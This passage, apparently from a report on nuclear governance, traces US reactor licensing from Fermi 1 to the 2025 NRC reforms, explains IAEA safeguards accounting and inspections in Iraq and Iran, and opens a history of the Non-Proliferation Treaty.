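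Trade unions challenged the permit in court and won on appeal in 1960. In June 1961 the Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to two. The majority held that the AEC could wait until the operating licence to make its definitive finding on safety. It reasoned that the company was building at its own risk and that the AEC could still refuse the licence. Justice William Douglas, in dissent, thought the AEC would have little real freedom to refuse after the company had invested millions.

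The reactor started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a zirconium plate came loose and blocked the flow of liquid sodium to part of the core, and some of the fuel melted. The designers had added the plate late in the project as a safety measure. Nobody was hurt, and the reactor ran again for a time before closing in 1972. The accident suggests that caution about an untried design near two large cities was reasonable, though it does not quite vindicate the advisers, who had complained of missing data and had not predicted a loose plate.

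The court case left the AEC's discretion intact, so the improvement had to come from Congress, which acted quickly. Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, had his staff study whether to separate promotion from regulation. They advised against it, mainly because they expected trouble finding enough qualified people for a purely regulatory agency. Anderson proposed three smaller reforms instead. The safety advisers would become a statutory body, the AEC would have to publish their reports on licence applications, and every reactor application would get a public hearing. The AEC disliked all three, but Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted.

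### Accident insurance with a ceiling

That bill was the Price-Anderson Act of August 1957, which dealt with insurance. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of coverage per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get, but nobody thought that was enough for a serious accident. General Electric told the Joint Committee in 1957 that it would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois if Congress did not act. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said his company would build its plant near New York City but not load the fuel.

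Congress had an official estimate of how bad a reactor accident could be from WASH-740, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study that the AEC published in March 1957. Its worst case assumed that a reactor about 30 miles from a large city released half of its accumulated radioactive material. The study estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. Its experts considered such an accident very unlikely, but they had no reliable way of calculating the odds.

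Under the act, the government would cover another $500 million per accident beyond the $60 million of private insurance, and total liability was capped at the combined $560 million. That was 8 per cent of the property damage in the worst case, though Congress could vote more money after an accident. The AEC had at first opposed any fixed limit because nobody could estimate the damage well enough to set one. Anderson chose $500 million "rather arbitrarily", in Walker and Wellock's words, to avoid giving the industry an unlimited government guarantee.

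Walker and Wellock regard the act as more a promotional measure than a regulatory one, and the figures support this view. The act gave victims a source of compensation they would not otherwise have had, but it also meant that reactor owners no longer had to fear the full cost of their worst accidents, which weakened one of the ordinary reasons a company has to be careful. Safety therefore depended more on licensing, just as the government was encouraging companies to build reactors.

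### Too many orders for the regulators

Utilities ordered four nuclear plants in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. The plants were also much larger than anything in operation. Between 1963 and 1969 the AEC issued 38 construction permits for reactors bigger than Oyster Creek, a 515-megawatt plant in New Jersey that did not start up until 1969. Until then, operators had experience only with reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. The AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970, while its caseload grew about sevenfold.

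Larger reactors created a new danger. A reactor keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after it shuts down, and if it loses its cooling water, the core can melt. The AEC had relied on the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity whatever happened inside. The safety advisers doubted that this would work for much larger cores, and the AEC set up a task force in 1966 at their urging. In 1967 the task force concluded that a molten core might break through the containment if the emergency cooling failed. Protecting the public now depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at full scale.

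In small tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, steam pressure kept emergency cooling water out of the simulated core, and about 90 per cent of the water escaped through the break that had caused the leak. The model core was only nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests could not show what would happen in a real plant. The AEC kept the results even from the Joint Committee while it wrote interim requirements for emergency cooling. Once the news came out, critics demanded a halt to licensing, and the AEC had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days. The final rule made what Walker and Wellock call small but important changes.

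In July 1971 the AEC lost a case over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. A law that took effect in 1970 required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. Fearing delays to licences, the AEC had read the law narrowly and planned to rely on other agencies' assessments. The Supreme Court had deferred to the AEC over the Fermi permit, but this time the federal appeals court in Washington made it change course, ruling that its reading "makes a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, persuaded his colleagues not to appeal. In October he told an industry audience that the AEC should act mainly as a referee and would no longer fight the industry's political battles.

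By then critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. In 1974 Congress split it into two new agencies, one for energy research and one, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for reactor regulation. The critics had had a strong case for years, but the government acted only after the 1973 oil embargo, when President Nixon asked for a new agency that could license nuclear plants faster. Impatience with safety reviews thus did much to bring about the most important safety reform since 1957. The reform still mattered, because the NRC had the final say on safety questions and was no longer in the same agency as officials whose job was to promote reactors.

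### Three Mile Island

The regulators were now independent, but they did not foresee the next accident. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The instrument readings were confusing, and the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant. They cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half of the core melted. The containment held. Of the 66 million curies of iodine-131 in the reactor, less than 20 curies reached the environment. Walker and Wellock cite studies that followed the local population for two decades and found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. But in the first few days nobody could be sure of this, and about 144,000 people left the area.

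The AEC and the NRC had expected a break in a large pipe to be the most likely cause of a reactor losing its coolant. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with a minor mechanical fault. Similar faults had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had gathered the reports and passed on the warning. The NRC created an office to do that. It also tightened the training and testing of operators, stationed at least two resident inspectors at each site and began to study small failures more seriously. With some prodding from Congress, it required each utility to prepare a plan for evacuating everyone within ten miles. It stopped issuing operating licences for a time and granted the next full-power licence in August 1980.

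Licensing proved useful at this point because plants needed a licence to keep running, so the NRC could impose the new requirements even on reactors that the AEC had approved years earlier. Companies that had started building under the loose rules of the 1960s were not exempt. The early law was weak on safety, but it gave later regulators legal authority over every plant, and they had a reason to use it after each embarrassment, lawsuit or accident.

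Some earlier decisions were much harder to correct. The NRC could require better training, evacuation plans and more reliable cooling, but it could not move a finished plant away from a city, and enlarging the containment building would have been almost as hard. The AEC had already issued permits for many of the large plants by the time the task force reported in 1967. It would have had more options if it had waited for the first of them to operate, although the utilities were already complaining bitterly about delays.

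### Britain after Windscale

Britain introduced reactor licensing only after an accident. The two Windscale reactors, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for British bombs. In October 1957 one of them caught fire and burned for days, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. No outside body had licensed the reactors, and the Atomic Energy Authority, a public corporation, both ran them and judged their safety.

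Parliament introduced licensing in 1959, and an inspectorate of nuclear installations began work the following year. The fire was probably not the only reason, since Britain was already building its first commercial nuclear power stations and would have needed rules for them anyway. The law was in place before those stations started up in 1962, but it exempted the Authority's own sites, so it did not cover reactors like the one that had burned.

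British licensing came 14 years after Trinity and American licensing nine. Counting from each country's own first bomb, Britain was quicker, at just under seven years. The larger difference is that the United States had a licensing system before its first serious accident. Fuel still melted at Fermi 1 and Three Mile Island, but the country already had trained reviewers, published rules and outside advisers to draw on.

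### The loosening since 2025

American policy is now moving the other way, toward faster licensing. On 23 May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to decide on any application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months. In 1970 the AEC took about that long on the construction permit alone. The order sets a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100 in 2024.

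The order attributes the slow growth of nuclear power to the NRC. By its count, 133 of the reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Part of that drop reflects a lack of applications, because utilities stopped ordering new plants after 1978, before the rules that followed Three Mile Island. Long and unpredictable reviews may have helped deter them, though.

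In March 2026 NRC officials said they would meet the deadline of 23 November, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). But by 1 September the planned dates for most of the major final rules had moved to between January and March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

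| Part of the system | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Review by the safety advisers | Only the reviews that the statute requires, with a focus on "novel or noteworthy" issues | Takes effect 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026 |
| Contested public hearings | Deadlines of 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on complexity | Final; applies to cases announced from 3 December 2026 |
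| Designs that the Energy or War Department has authorised | Applicants may reuse the earlier tests and analyses | Final since October 2026; in force 30 days after publication |
| Radiation protection | No more duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable"; dose limits stay | Proposed; final rule planned for February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | A rewrite of the core rules, 553 pages long as proposed | Proposed; final rule planned for February 2027 |

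Part 53, a set of licensing rules for new reactor types, became final in March 2026 but is not part of the programme under the order.

The NRC says it is speeding up reviews without lowering standards, and this is true of several of the rules as written. The new hearing deadlines do not change the licence standards, as The Vanguard USA explains in *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). The NRC also dropped a plan to bar non-lawyers from representing organisations at hearings. The Union of Concerned Scientists and others objected that the NRC's rule on reusing government test data could bypass independent civilian review. The NRC replied that it would still do its own reviews, and it added a passage confirming that the requirements had not changed.

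The NRC may not have enough staff to do those reviews. One of its commissioners, Bradley Crowell, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced staff. The White House wants to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The AEC also had too few staff for its applications in the late 1960s, which led to delays. Under fixed deadlines, overworked reviewers could not take longer, so they would have to review applications less thoroughly.

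The radiation proposal makes the clearest substantive change. Since 1946 American radiation experts have assumed that no dose can be certified as safe, so the existing rule requires operators to reduce exposure below the legal limits where they reasonably can. The executive order says that the underlying model, in which any dose above zero causes harm in proportion to its size, lacks a sound scientific basis. The evidence on small doses is hard to interpret, but that does not establish that they are harmless. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that it is difficult to tell cancers caused by small doses from those with other causes.

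McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". The worry is that doses could rise towards the limits. Some evidence from 1968 supports the NRC. Most plants that year released less than 3 per cent of the radioactivity that the limits allowed in liquids, and less than 1 per cent in gases. But only a few plants were running then, and the operators of a large new fleet might behave differently.

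Several of these changes affect the reforms that followed the Fermi dispute. The safety advisers have had a statutory role since 1957, and the new rule cuts their work to the minimum that the statute requires. It ends their routine review of licence renewals and their regular reviews of the NRC's safety research, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). They will still review first-of-a-kind designs, the cases most like Fermi, and the NRC may still ask them for other studies. They lose the right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The advisers pressed the AEC about molten cores in 1966, so their freedom to raise problems without being asked has been useful before.

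The order also blurs the 1974 division between promoting and regulating nuclear power. It says that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and it tells the agency to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power when it licenses reactors. Congress had already passed a law in 2024 requiring licensing that does not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The NRC is still a separate agency and does not build or sell reactors, so the order falls far short of recreating the AEC, but it brings back a milder form of the pressure under which the AEC approved the Fermi reactor.

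An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so Congress would have to do it. *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the House passed one bill to change the safety advisers' role and another to drop the hearing on certain licence applications when no affected party asks for one. As of mid-November, the Senate had not yet acted on the bill about the advisers.

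## Safeguards: how inspection of nuclear material was built up after 1957

The 1954 act that opened nuclear power to American companies also let the United States sell reactors and fuel abroad, where American licensing had no force. The IAEA, founded in 1957, took on the job of checking what buyers did with them. Its safeguards are accounts and inspections meant to detect any diversion of peaceful nuclear material to weapons. The agency had no inspection rules until 1961, and it did not agree on rules for finding plants that a government had kept secret until 1997.

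### From a uranium bank to an inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency was first conceived as a bank for nuclear material, with little role for inspection. In *Atoms for Peace*, his 1953 speech to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower asked the nuclear powers to donate uranium and fissile material to a new international body, which would guard it and allocate it for medicine, farming and electricity. He hoped the donations would also shrink the stockpiles available for bombs. The Baruch Plan had failed seven years earlier, and Eisenhower saw a "great virtue" in a scheme that could begin without the suspicions that proposals for worldwide inspection aroused.

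Molotov, who was again the Soviet foreign minister, objected that the plan would spread stocks of weapon-grade material around the world. His American counterpart, John Foster Dulles, doubted this. David Fischer, a former IAEA official, recounts in his history of the agency that the diplomat Gerard Smith had to explain to Dulles that Molotov was better informed than he was. When the Soviets asked how the Americans proposed to stop the spread, the Americans could reply only that "ways could be found".

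In November 1954, with the Soviet Union refusing to take part, the United States suggested that the agency might handle requests for material without holding any itself. Eight countries, several of them uranium producers, drafted a statute. The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955, and 81 countries approved the text in 1956. Member states had only one legal duty, to pay their share of the costs. They did not have to accept inspection unless they received help from the agency.

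At the final conference on the IAEA's statute in October 1956, the United States got the Thai delegation to propose adding a clause that let a state invite the agency to inspect that state's own plants. Fischer recalled in the IAEA's bulletin in 1997 that most of those present thought this was naive: "What nation in its right mind would inflict safeguards upon itself?" Yet the IAEA now relies on that clause to inspect the many states that gave up nuclear weapons under the NPT. The statute was weak, but when governments were ready to accept inspection more than a decade later, they already had an agency with the power to carry it out.

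### Reactors spread before the inspectors did

According to Fischer, the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959. The IAEA approved its first inspection rules more than a year later. Under most of the American agreements, the United States would carry out checks that the IAEA would eventually take over. The Soviet Union, which had agreements with 26 countries by 1968, asked for no inspections but required its customers to return their used fuel, including the plutonium in it.

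Knowledge spread too. In August 1955 about 1,500 delegates met in Geneva for a UN conference on peaceful nuclear energy, and governments competed to release secrets. France published the method for reprocessing spent fuel. The only nuclear technologies that stayed secret were uranium enrichment and the design of the bomb.

Weiss (2003), in an essay also called *Atoms for Peace*, considers it long settled that this helped more countries get the bomb. In the clearest case, India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

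An article in the IAEA Bulletin (2003) accepts that the policy spread nuclear know-how faster and to more states, but argues that secrecy would not have stopped the spread and that, without the policy, a framework of rules would probably not have existed. The agency has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but secrecy had already failed to stop the Soviet Union and Britain from building bombs. There is also some evidence that cooperation restrained a few countries for a time. The Wilson Center's *Atoms for Peace Conference 2003* (2003) reports the view of José Goldemberg, of Brazil's environment ministry, that a 1955 agreement with the United States, which led to a small educational reactor, initially forestalled a Brazilian bomb effort. Brazil later started a weapons programme, then gave it up.

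The size of the effect is uncertain because there is no version of the 1950s with fewer exports to compare against. The order of events is easier to criticise, because the suppliers had the most leverage before they delivered the reactors, when the IAEA had no inspection rules to offer them. The agency still both promotes and controls nuclear technology, and *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance* (Law and Ho, 2023) examines the lessons of this double role for AI.

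### From small reactors to all declared material

The IAEA expanded its inspection rules in stages, each known by the number of its information circular (INFCIRC). The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the date and scope of each stage.

| Board approval | Document | What it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1961 | INFCIRC/26 | Reactors under 100 megawatts of heat and small research facilities | Large reactors (added in 1964) and fuel plants |
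| 1965, extended in 1966 and 1968 | INFCIRC/66 | Reactors of all sizes, then reprocessing, conversion and fuel fabrication plants | Enrichment plants, and usually anything outside the particular deal |
| April 1971 | INFCIRC/153 | All nuclear material in peaceful use in a non-nuclear-weapon state | Secret plants, in practice |
| May 1997 | INFCIRC/540, the model Additional Protocol | More information and wider access, including to undeclared places | States that do not accept it |

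A document of this kind binds a state only once the state has signed an agreement based on it.

Governments disliked the idea of foreigners walking around their most advanced laboratories, and the 1961 inspection rules reflected this. The Soviet Union, India and some other developing countries strongly opposed the rules. The IAEA's head needed a country's formal consent before sending it an inspector, and had to ask the government informally first, to spare it the embarrassment of a formal refusal. Routine visits required at least a week's notice. The host government chose the inspector's route and means of travel, and one of its officials normally accompanied the inspector.

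In 1963 the Soviet Union reversed its position and began to support safeguards, which made the 1965 rules possible. Those rules let inspectors go anywhere in a plant. As the NPT became likely, industrial countries without nuclear weapons realised they would have to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they got stricter limits on inspectors. Under the 1971 rules, routine inspectors could visit only agreed "strategic points" in a plant, less often than before, and could perform only listed tasks. The IAEA could now check far more material, but with less freedom inside each plant. Even on those terms, its agreement with the European Atomic Energy Community took six years to negotiate and bring into force.

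### How the accounts work

Nuclear inspectors use much the same method as an auditor checking a warehouse, which is possible because fissile material can be weighed (whether AI has anything comparable is a separate question). The operator divides a plant into areas and keeps an account for each:

1. Measure the opening stock.
2. Add everything that came in or that the plant produced during the period.
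3. Subtract everything that left.
4. Measure the closing stock, and subtract that too.

The remainder is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 300 kg of plutonium, separates 8,000 kg from spent fuel and ships out 7,900 kg. It should have 400 kg left. If its operators find only 370 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kg.

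At an ordinary power reactor, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, because the fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and sends it through pipes and tanks, where some of it sticks to the equipment and every measurement has an error. The plant's accounts will therefore almost never balance exactly, even if no one has diverted any material.

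The IAEA uses the *significant quantity* to judge whether a shortfall matters. This is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Inspectors also need to find a loss before the state can turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA's glossary estimates how long that would take if everything else for the bomb were ready, and the agency's traditional timeliness goals roughly follow these estimates.

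| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium, or highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxides and other compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

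As the first row shows, a state with plutonium metal and everything else prepared could finish the weapon components in ten days, so inspectors who met their one-month detection goal might still be too late.

The glossary gives 1 per cent as the expected measurement uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing. For the 8,000 kg at the plant in the example, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The missing 30 kg, enough for nearly four bombs, is well within that error, so inspectors could not tell from the accounts whether anyone had stolen it.

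Detection is even harder than this suggests, because the 1 per cent is a standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, the measurements at a plant with nothing missing would be off by more than 80 kg, in either direction, about one year in three. Inspectors who accepted one false alarm every twenty years on average would have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg. They would still miss a theft of exactly that size half the time. A theft would have to reach about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95 per cent chance of setting off the alarm.

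Balancing the accounts every month helps, because only about 670 kg passes through the plant in that time, and 1 per cent of that is less than one significant quantity. A thief could still take a few kilograms at a time. Random measurement errors partly cancel out over a year, so the accounts might still reveal the loss, but if a badly calibrated instrument always errs in the same direction, its errors would add up to the full 80 kg again.

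### Seals, cameras and visits

Better weighing can't close a gap of that size, so the IAEA also watches the routes by which material could leave. Inspectors seal containers and equipment so they can tell whether anyone has opened them since the last visit, and cameras record what happens between visits. The state has to hand over a plant's design early, so that inspectors can check the building against the drawings and know where the pipes lead. Inspectors also send samples to the agency's laboratories and compare the results with the operator's figures.

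These measures make theft harder to hide. A state might report larger shipments than it made, but the IAEA can compare them with the receiver's records. It might replace fuel assemblies with dummies, which radiation measurements can expose. It might also borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection, but seals and cameras there make this risky.

An intact seal also means inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record is broken, inspectors have to remeasure everything, and they need the state's permission to do so.

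Critics in the 1970s and 1980s, including some influential Americans, argued at length over whether the IAEA could ever safeguard a large reprocessing plant in Germany or Japan. The arithmetic gives their doubts some support. But Fischer called the preoccupation "mufomania". He thought a government determined to get a bomb was more likely to build a secret plant than to take "teaspoonfuls of plutonium" from an inspected one, and that the argument drew attention away from what Iraq and North Korea were doing.

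### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969. Twice a year, inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, where it had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage building. These occupied little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) by Thorne, a former IAEA safeguards official who led one of the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but the IAEA had no hard information.

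In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it had that could help make nuclear weapons, and told the IAEA to inspect and dismantle it. In its first declaration, Iraq denied having any weapons-usable material. The first inspection team arrived in May and quickly found most of the fuel the agency had been counting before the war, including highly enriched uranium the Iraqis had buried in farmland during the bombing.

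The inspectors could not tell what the rest of Tuwaitha had been used for, because someone had stripped the bombed buildings and scattered debris to hide what had been there. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a factory for electrical transformers, they noticed that the site had needed an enormous supply of electricity. Soon afterwards, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the Manhattan Project helped identify the discs as magnets for calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes electromagnetically. The United States had used calutrons during the Second World War and abandoned them once it had a better method, and hardly anyone had expected a country to try them again.

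The second team searched for the magnets in June. Guards refused to let the inspectors into a military camp, but two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment. In its 1991 account, the IAEA treated the photographs as evidence for its conclusion that Iraq had a secret enrichment programme.

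On 7 July Iraq admitted to working on three methods of enrichment. It also had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, or about 40 IAEA significant quantities. In September inspectors seized documents on bomb design from a building in Baghdad. When the inspectors refused to give the documents back, Iraqi officials held them in the building's parking lot for days.

The IAEA later found no sign that Iraq had succeeded in producing a weapon, according to a summary by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. But by January 1991 Iraq had plants running to prepare uranium for enrichment on a production scale, writes Garry Dillon, who later headed the agency's Iraq team. An IAEA document records Iraq's admission that it had also tried a short cut, a plan to convert the uranium in its reactor fuel into metal, with a target date of April 1991. The work was behind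 schedule when air raids stopped it in January. Inspectors came only twice a year, so the plan might have advanced far before anyone noticed that the fuel was missing.

Fischer rejects the common explanation for the failure, which is that the law allowed inspectors to look only where Iraq had declared something. The 1971 rules let the agency demand special inspections, but it hardly ever did. The people who wrote those rules knew that a state might build secret plants, but they assumed that intelligence services would find them and tip off the inspectors. However, governments did not usually share intelligence with the IAEA, and the agency would probably have declined it. Nor did anyone think that states would let inspectors search freely for hidden factories. The legal power was narrow, and neither the agency nor its members had much wish to test it.

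The same agency was much more successful in Iraq over the following years. An IAEA report reproduced by the American group FAS describes how Iraq continued to hide parts of its programme, but Hymans (2014) concludes that inspections and economic sanctions together eliminated the programme during the 1990s. The American and British governments did not accept this until after they had invaded in 2003. The inspectors had a Security Council mandate, foreign intelligence and a defeated host country, which no ordinary safeguards agreement could give them.

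### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began a review of its methods called Programme 93+2, after the two years it was supposed to take. Some of the resulting measures needed no new legal authority, some clearly did, and many were arguable. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014) explains that the member states chose to put the doubtful measures into one new document, which kept the rules uniform and avoided a long and perhaps inconclusive debate about what the existing agreements already allowed. But a state could then refuse the new document and argue that the agency had no right to use any of the measures in it.

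The board approved the model protocol in May 1997, nearly six years after the discoveries in Iraq. A state that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research that uses no nuclear material and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places outside the declared plants, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of enriched uranium.

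Inspectors still have to know where to look. Fischer noted that American satellites had revealed two undeclared facilities in North Korea, and that in 1977 a Soviet satellite had spotted South Africa's preparations for a nuclear test. He expected the IAEA to still need governments' intelligence even with the protocol in force.

The protocol allows the agency eventually to conclude that *all* nuclear material in a state with a full safeguards agreement is in peaceful use. According to figures from about 2021 reported by Hiroshima for Peace, the agency had reached this conclusion for 72 countries. It was still evaluating whether 60 others had hidden anything, and another 45 had no protocol in force. In those 105 countries, the agency could vouch only for the declared material, as it could have in Iraq in 1990.

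Safeguards are least extensive in the states that have nuclear weapons. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. But they covered only particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states, under voluntary agreements. The IAEA has also complained that its funding has not kept pace with demand.

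### Iran before and after June 2025

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but stopped applying it in February 2021. As a result, inspectors lost access to the workshops that make its centrifuges, though they could still enter its declared enrichment plants. They carried out inspections in Iran almost daily until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

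The IAEA therefore had detailed information about Iran's uranium. It estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reports that the stockpile was about ten bombs' worth, and that before the war the agency had seen no indication of a systematic weapons programme.

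Some questions remained open, mainly about uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board ruled that Iran's failure to cooperate on such matters since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel's air strikes began that morning, and the United States joined nine days later.

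Access has since gone through several stages:

- *September 2025.* Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections, which World Nuclear News describes in *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*.
- *November 2025.* Inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board (IAEA, 2025). The board then passed a resolution demanding full cooperation, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement in response, as Davenport reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).
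- *February 2026.* The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and there were more strikes on nuclear facilities.
- *September 2026.* The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026) cites an IAEA report that Iran had given inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in the latest reporting period. The board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant that month.

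Grossi's next report, dated 13 November 2026, covers the situation after that visit. Inspectors had seen nothing apart from Bushehr, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency could not give the location or condition of the 440.9 kg, or of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, and could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly cautions that this is not evidence of diversion, and that 440.9 kg is an estimate for one day in June 2025, so the stock today is uncertain. The agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was.

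The traditional goal for material of this kind is to detect a loss within a month. By the November report, the uranium had gone unverified for 17 months.

Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It also accuses the Americans and Israelis of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. The board's finding came a day before the first attack, though that doesn't show that one caused the other. The Baruch Plan had raised a similar problem, since inspection would have revealed potential targets in the Soviet Union. Grossi says safeguards cannot be suspended under any circumstances. He may be right about the law, but he cannot force Iran to let inspectors in.

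### What inspection cannot stop

North Korea is the clearest case in which inspectors detected a violation but detection made little difference. After it gave the IAEA its first declaration in 1992, laboratory samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused a special inspection, later announced that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA's board can report a state to the Security Council, but any further action depends on what governments are willing to do.

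Safeguards seem to make a bomb slower and more expensive to build. Iraq built a secret industry from scratch, at great cost, and turned to its inspected fuel only when war was close. It may have done so partly because it had so little of that fuel, but fear of discovery probably mattered too. The total effect of safeguards could be larger than the known cases suggest, because those cases would not include countries that never tried to cheat because they expected to get caught.

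Starting inspections late also makes accounting harder, because the equation depends on a reliable figure for the opening stock. If a country made plutonium for years before the first inspector arrived, that figure is whatever its government declares, and checking it means reconstructing the history of every reactor and plant. In North Korea this involved a few years of work at a small site. The United States and the Soviet Union had been producing fissile material for well over a decade before the IAEA had any inspection rules.

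Inspectors also cannot object to a stockpile merely because it is dangerous. Safeguards set no upper limit on enrichment, and Iran broke no safeguards rule by enriching uranium to 60 per cent, provided that it declared the material and let inspectors count it. Inspectors watched the stock grow almost day by day until it was enough for about ten bombs. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had proposed keeping enrichment plants out of national hands for this reason, but governments had rejected that idea before the IAEA existed.

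## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a rule made after five states had the bomb

Most countries that let the IAEA count all their nuclear material do so because they promised to in the NPT. By the time the treaty opened for signature in 1968, five states had tested nuclear weapons. The treaty let them keep those weapons, and its main purpose was to stop other states from building any.

### Why two rivals wanted the same treaty

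Ireland wanted a non-proliferation treaty well before either superpower did. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, took the idea to the United Nations in 1958, and in December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution. The resolution called on states with nuclear weapons not to hand them over to others, and on the rest not to make or acquire them. The treaty's first two articles contain much the same terms, but the resolution was not binding. The United States and the Soviet Union began drafting a treaty only in the mid-1960s because, according to Gibbons (2021), they took longer to work out how much widespread proliferation would endanger them.

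In the 1950s, Eisenhower thought the bomb would spread whatever the United States did, and his administration was open to letting some allies have it. Political scientists disagree about why American policy changed. Nicholas Miller's *Stopping the Bomb*, discussed in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), attributes the change to China's first test in October 1964. American officials had assumed that a few friendly countries could get the bomb without many others following. After China's test, they feared that each new nuclear state would push others to build bombs too, and that exceptions for friendly countries would become hard to control.

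Andrew Coe, one of the reviewers, thinks the change began earlier, after France's first test in 1960. From 1961 the Kennedy administration discouraged allies from getting nuclear weapons, tried to talk France out of keeping its own, and announced its support for the Irish resolution. Coe also sees a puzzle in Miller's account. The United States managed to stop most countries even after six had the bomb, so why couldn't it have armed a few friends and stopped the rest? He and Jane Vaynman answer with an argument about the Soviet Union:

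1. If the United States lets an ally have the bomb, the Soviet Union will let one of its own allies have it.
2. With allies on both sides armed, neither superpower gains much over the other.
3. Both lose influence over the newly armed allies.
4. Both would therefore do better if nobody else got the bomb, but neither can arrange this without the other's help.

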